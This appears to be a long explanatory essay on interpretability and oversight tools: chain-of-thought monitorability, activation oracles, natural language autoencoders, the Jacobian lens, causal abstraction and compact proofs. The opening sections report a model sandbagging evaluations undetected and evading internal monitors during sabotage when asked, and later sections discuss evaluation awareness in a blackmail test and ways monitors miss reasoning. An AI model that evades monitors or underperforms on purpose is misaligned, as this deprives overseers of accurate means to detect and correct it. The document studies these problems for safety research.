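Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning for a task by comparing its accuracy with and without that reasoning. They can also insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on the text. Otherwise, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake.

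Neel Nanda takes this as a warning about monitoring chains of thought, which he doesn't expect to work forever. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside reviews of an Anthropic paper, he argues that the hardest tasks take many steps, which pushes models to write down their reasoning, but that more capable models can do more before writing each token.

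### Monitorability in 2026

A monitor can work with an incomplete chain of thought if the chain contains enough to reveal misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease", with lower scores at most output lengths.

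*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's description of two conditions under which OpenAI tested Astra. In the first, the testers did not interfere with the model's signals to the monitor. In the second, they tried to get the model to evade the monitor. They found in the second condition that Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. These results do not show how often Astra would try to do either without being instructed to.

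A related measure is controllability, a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought. OpenAI earlier reported that reasoning models struggle to do this, which was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. Forkast reports controllability of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra, figures that, if accurate, make OpenAI's earlier finding much less reassuring.

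OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80 of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40, the number of flags halves although behaviour has not improved. To the extent that the flags depended on chains of thought, we need to know how much the monitor's recall fell before we can interpret the drop in flags.

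OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in a code within ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, but the limit depends on how much a model can compute before it has to write something. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more steps per token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

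Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says the Astra results underline the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

### Asking a second model about an activation

One alternative is to train a second language model to read the first one's activations. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced, researchers insert an activation h into the second model's input where a word would normally go, and add a question q. Training then makes the correct answer a, with words a₁, a₂ and so on, as probable as possible:

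L = −Σ log P(aᵢ | h, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

This requires activations whose contents the researchers already know, which they get by putting an instruction in the original conversation. For example, if a user asks the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, the researchers know what the activations before that reply should contain and can write a question and answer about it.

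Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They found that oracles answer better if they first learn a more general task, reconstructing text from an activation. In one version, the model receives an activation and has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it.

An oracle's answer is true if the activation contains the information it gives, but training checks this only for facts that researchers could plant. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simply rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether a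 model thinks the user is Russian can answer plausibly without using the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the description in the middle is a passage of text. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, turns an activation h into a description z. A reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared error:

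L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructed activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it generates several descriptions, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

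This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This kept the output readable, but it also means that the verbaliser starts out trained to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts.

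The method has led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

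### Whether the translator makes things up

The main objection to these tools is that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it can add its own inferences. Suppose an activation encodes only that the text is a multiple-choice chemistry question. The verbaliser could infer that the model probably suspects a test, and write that it does. The description would sound reasonable, but the verbaliser would have added the suspicion. A linear probe has much less capacity to add such inferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that nobody can trace a sentence in a description to a particular part of the activation.

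Some claims in the descriptions are easy to check because they concern the input text. These claims were false at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about the theme of a passage were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

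The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. This suggests that errors persist because a false claim, such as the name of the wrong Korean chronicle, can still help the reconstructor produce an activation close to the right one, and training rewards closeness. The effect of deleting a single claim was too noisy to show whether that claim was true.

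The two parts might also share a code, so that the reconstructor decodes a description differently from how a person would read it. To test this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

To test claims about what the model is thinking, which none of the above does, the researchers edited a description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete the rhyme about the "starving rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. The steering succeeded about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house". But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

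A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random direction. This is good evidence that the edited wording corresponds to something that affects the choice, though it would be stronger if they had also tested an edit to an irrelevant part of the description. The original behaviour also varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

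They then tested claims that the model knew it was being evaluated. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if any of them mentioned an evaluation. This flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed any suspicion in writing. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The rate rose when they steered the model towards a direction for "being tested" and fell when they steered it away.

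These results show that the measure responds to the right conditions, but they do not rule out the objection. More realistic prompts also give a verbaliser fewer cues to guess from. If steering changes the descriptions, the verbaliser can read the added direction, but this does not show that the model was using that direction beforehand. The researchers recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, but not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being evaluated.

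It can also miss awareness that is obvious from the model's written reasoning. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less awareness of the test than that reasoning did. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Descriptions that show no awareness are therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test.

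### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens leaves less room for invention because it involves no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. They nudge the activation at layer ℓ very slightly and calculate how the final layer changes, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives one matrix for each layer:

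J_ℓ = E [∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to score tokens, and norm is the rescaling applied before it. An older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and works poorly in earlier layers. The averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. No part of the method is trained to produce explanations, and its output is only a ranked list of tokens. If a person turns "fake" and "scenario" into a sentence about the model's suspicions, that sentence is her own interpretation.

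Each token also has a direction in the activations, which allows a causal test. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. If the two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, the swap would change the activation (3, 0.5, 2) to (0.5, 3, 2), leaving everything else unchanged. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

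Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction works only because it already contains some of the answer "8". Nanda reproduced the paper's core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and accepts this argument, although the two swaps worked about equally well on some of his own prompts.

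Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. To test whether it has a special role, they found directions for concepts without using the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and swapped the parts separately. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The other test used two-step questions.

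| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Performance on these tasks depends mostly on the small J-space part. The researchers compare this part to the global workspace, which, in a theory from neuroscience, makes a few pieces of information available to many brain processes at once.

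A model also does much without using the J-space. When it read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. Seeing a concept in the lens therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for its current task.

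A concept's absence from the lens's output is even less informative. The lens can't show a concept that has no single-token name, gives mostly noise in the first third of the network, and doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. Nanda also expects many false positives, and thinks the lens will be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

Reading the J-space may still complement chain-of-thought monitoring. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school maths problems if it had to answer directly than if it could write out its working. They take this to mean that the model can keep intermediate results either in writing or in the J-space. If models come to write down less of their reasoning, a tool that reads the J-space could recover some of the reasoning that chain-of-thought monitoring would miss.

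### What a model reports about itself

Asking a model what it is thinking is simplest, but its answer could come from its activations or from what people usually write about thinking. Experimenters can distinguish the two by adding known content to the activations. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought, and began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. With nothing implanted, its most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected the lens direction for "lightning" while the model read the prompt, it named lightning, and it named the injected concept in most such trials. When they injected only the part of a concept that lay outside the J-space, the model rarely named the concept, even at several times the strength.

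So some reports depend on the content they describe. The test shows that the model can name an implanted concept, but it doesn't show that the model can tell whether one is there, because the researchers supplied the claim that it had detected one.

A model's reports about how it reached an answer are less reliable. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating the approximate total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Dehaene and colleagues compare this to people, who also invent explanations for mental processes they cannot observe.

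Suppressing the strongest J-space directions made Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models describe their own processing in flatter, more mechanical language, while random disturbances of the same size had little effect. In a control experiment, the same suppression also flattened the models' descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space evidently helps these models write about experience, whether their own or someone else's, so the result gives no particular reason to believe that their reports about themselves describe a real inner state.

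## What counts as an explanation of a neural network

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 describes a correct method, but the attribution graph showed that the model used a different one. Rejecting the account for that reason assumes that an explanation of a network has to match what happens inside it. Some researchers have tried to define that standard precisely, and others have shown that explanations can easily pass common tests for it even when they contradict each other.

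### Four conditions on an explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. For each condition, the table gives an invented explanation of the answer "95" that fails to meet it.

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
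|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the system around it | "The software always picks the most probable token" |
| Ontic | It refers to things that exist in the network, such as activations | "Imagine a careful pupil with a pencil" |
| Causal-mechanistic | It traces the steps that lead from input to output | "Models of this size get most two-digit sums right" |
| Falsifiable | An experiment could contradict it | "The model used whichever features it needed" |

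A claim can fail these conditions and still be true and useful, as when a probe serves as a monitor.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises has absorbed regularities from its training data, so its internal computation is an implicit explanation that researchers can extract. They call an extracted explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. For the small transformer that learned modular addition with Fourier transforms, a program that adds and carries would be behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

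This project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it is false, a network could have a definite mechanism that nobody can understand.

### The case for philosophy

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define a mechanism as philosophers of science do, as a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. People who know the mechanism know where they could intervene. Williams and colleagues argue that the field needs philosophy because some of its open problems include questions that experiments alone cannot settle.

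Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, and for the property it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. In the OthelloGPT experiments, researchers kept looking for the same kind of vehicle, a direction, but changed the content from "black piece" to "my piece".

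A lie detector also needs a definition of lying, and someone has to decide whether models have the mental states that the definition requires. That decision affects how we interpret the probe that didn't flag a model's false denials to free users. If the model's persona for those users didn't believe it had the hidden goal, the denials were not lies, and the probe was right not to flag them.

Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a model has a unique idealised explanation for a given set of inputs. The two positions are partly compatible because descriptions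 at different levels can all be true. Two descriptions at the same level that conflict over what the network computes are a more serious problem, and an auditor needs a test that can reject one of them.

### Causal abstraction

To check whether an explanation's steps match a network's, we need a way to compare a step such as "this name is repeated" with a vector of activations. Causal abstraction does this with a map between the two.

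Let N be the network, A an algorithm with named variables, and τ a map that turns the network's activations into values of those variables. If i is an intervention that sets some of the activations, let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the algorithm's variables. A is a causal abstraction of N if every state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network and, for every input x and every allowed intervention i,

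τ(N(x, i)) = A(x, ω(i))

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

Consider a tiny network that scores three yes-or-no questions. The inputs a, b and c are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a yes to c is worth three points instead of one. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = a + b + c

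h₂ = a + b − c

y = 2h₁ − h₂ = a + b + 3c

Our candidate algorithm first computes S = a + b and then y = S + 3c. Neither neuron holds S, but their average does, and half the difference between them is c. These two formulas give us the map τ. We can now test the algorithm with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an algorithm to predict the result:

1. Run the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The neurons are (2, 0), S is 1 and the output is 4.
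2. Run the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. The neurons are (2, 2) and S is 2.
3. Put the new S into the algorithm's first run. It predicts 2 + 3 = 5.
4. Do the same in the network, setting the neurons' average to 2 and keeping half their difference at 1. The neurons become (3, 1) and the output is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

The prediction is right for every pair of inputs, so the algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy (the share of such predictions that are right) is 100%. Swapping only one of the two neurons would have given 4 or 2.

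The test can also reject an algorithm. Suppose someone claims that the network first computes T = b + 3c and then adds a. The inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both produce the neuron values (2, 0), but T is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. No map can recover T from these neurons, so the claim is false.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

The rejected algorithm passes if we give the network a third hidden neuron, h₃ = a, and leave it unconnected to the output. T now equals 2h₁ − h₂ − h₃. If we replace T and hold h₂ and h₃ fixed, the output is always the new T plus the old a, as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm that starts with S still passes. The two algorithms differ on what the network adds first, and the rejected one passes only because of a neuron that we could delete without changing any output.

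In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such conflicts are in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

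When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, whose parts have to serve many tasks. But these are toy networks, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large one. In the last few layers of a bigger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits.

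Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always narrow the choice to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network that copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does an equally small circuit containing only B. We can choose between explanations by intervening on the neurons and comparing the network's output with what each circuit predicts. If X is 1 and we set A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit containing only A predicts 0. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts the output correctly under every such intervention.

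How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist may be content with any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour. That is reasonable within the range of inputs and interventions already tested. Outside that range, rival explanations can make different predictions, and an auditor who has found only one does not know that the others exist.

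### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the three-neuron example, the map τ was a simple linear formula. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as long as interventions use only values that some input could produce. The proof rests on five assumptions:

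- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Our example satisfies the second assumption only with the third neuron. With two neurons, the network discarded information, which is why we could reject the T algorithm. The third neuron restored that information. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost certainly satisfy this assumption before training, if we ignore rounding. Once a layer identifies its input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input, run any algorithm on it, and select an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. Because the map itself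 runs the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to find such maps by training. They used the Mary and John task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the largest model, a powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

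Allowing only linear maps prevents the most extreme failures, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since both maps in the three-neuron example were linear. Sutter and colleagues consider the restriction sensible when there is good reason to think that the features in question are linear. However, the result is not evidence that they are linear, because the test assumes it. A strictly linear test could also miss real structure, such as the circle in which some models store the days of the week.

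Researchers can also report how complex a map had to be to reach a given accuracy, or test the map on new data. Testing on new data looks more promising to me for routine use, since it needs no theory of how networks store information. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that captured how the model handles repeated names should have stayed accurate on new ones.

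### Controls for dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found what looked like brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this to interpretability research, where saliency maps, autoencoders, probes and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

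The proposed control is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means a random network would rarely do as well. If three of 100 copies match the real score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

This control changes the interpretation of some familiar results. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. Random networks do well because their activations still depend on the text, which is also why autoencoders find sensible features in them. The control undermines the claim that the trained layers learned to compute the information,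 though it doesn't show that they lack it.

Probes can also do better on a trained model than on a control with random layers. In one test, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the initial word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation, and passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, which is evidence that training had added something.

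Testing an explanation against randomised copies of a network takes little enough compute to be practical for large models, but it rules out only explanations that would also fit a random network. It would not help to choose between neurons A and B in the two-neuron example, where both explanations describe something real.

### Predicting a network's structure before looking

A theory that predicts what researchers will find inside a network leaves them less freedom to fit an explanation afterwards. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, has produced a striking example. Suppose that a process with three hidden states emits the tokens A, B and C, and that each state favours a different token. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, and update it with Bayes' rule:

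new belief in state s ∝ old belief in s × probability of the token in s

Suppose each state emits its most likely token 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, and the state never changes. If an observer starts with equal belief in each state and sees A, the belief becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If B comes next, it becomes (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

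In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a process whose state changes. The possible beliefs about that state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They calculated the fractal from the process, trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, and fitted a linear map from its residual stream to the beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which became sharper as training went on. In another process, some beliefs gave the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. The transformer represented these beliefs differently, although the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see it.

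The linear map is a probe, so it shows that the beliefs are present with the predicted geometry, but not that the model uses them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) came closer to a mechanism. Attention combines earlier tokens in parallel, whereas Bayes' rule takes them one at a time. They adjusted the belief-update equations for this difference and predicted the attention patterns of small transformers as well as the geometry. Both experiments depend on knowing the process that generated the data. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind human language, so researchers cannot make the same predictions for a model like Claude.

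Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns which solutions a network learns and when. It starts from the fact that many changes to a network's weights barely affect its performance. For a given solution, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a lower value means a simpler solution. With one weight and a loss of w², the range of weights within ε of the minimum loss has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴.

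A Bayesian learner with n training examples favours the solution with the lowest value of

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss. Suppose that a crude solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, while a better one has L = 0.05 and λ = 10. The crude solution wins until n reaches about 1,120, and then the learner switches. The theory therefore predicts sudden moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

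Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using tiny networks like those Elhage and colleagues had trained to store features as pentagons. Their analysis identified regular polygons as possible resting points and related the switches between them to the learning coefficient. Ordinary training passed through the same polygons, moving from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then tracked an estimate of the learning coefficient while training a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. Plateaus in the estimate divided training into stages, and separate measurements showed that the model acquired different abilities in them, such as using attention heads to continue repeated sequences. The estimate indicated when the model's structure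 changed, but the researchers needed other methods to identify what had changed.

Urdshals and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for larger Pythia models and found that it tracks how much the models can be compressed. This extends the measurement beyond toy models, but the coefficient describes a network's overall complexity and doesn't predict a particular mechanism. The theory is also about idealised Bayesian learning, and applying it to how networks are actually trained relies more on experiments than on proof.

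### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues have tried to turn these concerns into a standard set of tests. They recommend that researchers report results on all five dimensions in the table, including unfavourable results, and compare their method with baselines such as random directions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the parts' real effects? | Correlation between a part's score and the effect of intervening on it |
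| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of prompts on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance after removing the parts, or everything else |
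| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it |

For causal validity, let M be the model's performance on the behaviour. Then

necessity = 1 − M(without the parts) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(with only the parts) / M(original)

Suppose a network copies its input to neurons A and B, and the behaviour to be explained is outputting 1 when the input is 1. Neuron A has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because B still produces the output when A is removed. A and B together score 1 on both measures. A researcher who reported only sufficiency would have accepted A as the whole mechanism and missed B.

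Large models have too many parts for anyone to test every combination in this way. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that running all five kinds of test may require too many resources for large studies, that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another. A high score on every dimension also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would score that high. Repeating a method with different seeds may find some alternatives, but only those that the same method can find.

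## Proofs and estimates of rare failures from a model's structure

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, an auditor can ask what each one lets her prove instead of choosing between them. A valid proof that a model fails on at most 1% of inputs holds however many rival explanations exist. The explanation only has to make the proof short enough to carry out. Researchers have proved such bounds for very small transformers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to replace proofs with estimates that could work for large models.

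### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the model, but each number added to the sequence multiplies the cases to check by 64.

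The researchers then worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. In the sequence 39, 40, 39, 39, the 40 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 39s combined.

This knowledge shortens the proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could prove that a model that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on more complicated ones. For example, to cover the sequence 12, 40, 7, 30, they only had to check sequences that use its numbers, keep 40 as the largest and 30 as the last, and contain at most one other value, such as 12, 40, 12, 30 and 7, 40, 7, 30. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth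 power. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the explanation of how the model works.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees weaken because a short proof bounds parts of the model separately and assumes the worst case for each. Suppose one part adds 10 to the correct answer's score when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives a bound of only 0. If we group everything that depends on the largest number before taking the minimum, the bound is 10. The last two rows of the table show how much this grouping helped.

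The tightness of a guarantee can also measure how faithful an explanation is. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs tended to give tighter guarantees for models where the assumption was closer to true. Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof has to allow for the most damaging values of whatever the explanation leaves out.

That requirement is also the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the proof had to cover the case where the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They call such errors structureless noise, because no known pattern explains why they don't build up. If 100 independent errors of 0.01 are equally likely to be positive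 or negative, their total is typically about 0.1 but could be 1. With 10,000 such errors, the typical total is about 1 and the worst case is 100, so the gap widens as networks grow.

The looseness matters most for rare failures. The cubic proof guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 4.7%, nearly 60 times the real rate of 0.08%. A similar proof for a large model could be correct and still be almost useless for bounding the rate of a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

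### Heuristic arguments

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs will not scale to large networks because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it because they know of no pattern in the digits. A heuristic argument makes this reasoning explicit. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then adjusts the estimate. The result is a best guess that finding more structure could overturn. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

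Mean propagation is the simplest method of this kind. It passes averages through a network as if its parts were independent. Suppose that A and B are each 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and that a network computes their product. Mean propagation estimates the average product as 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If A and B are copies of the same input, the right answer is 1/2. Covariance propagation finds it by also tracking how pairs of quantities vary together:

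E[AB] = E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

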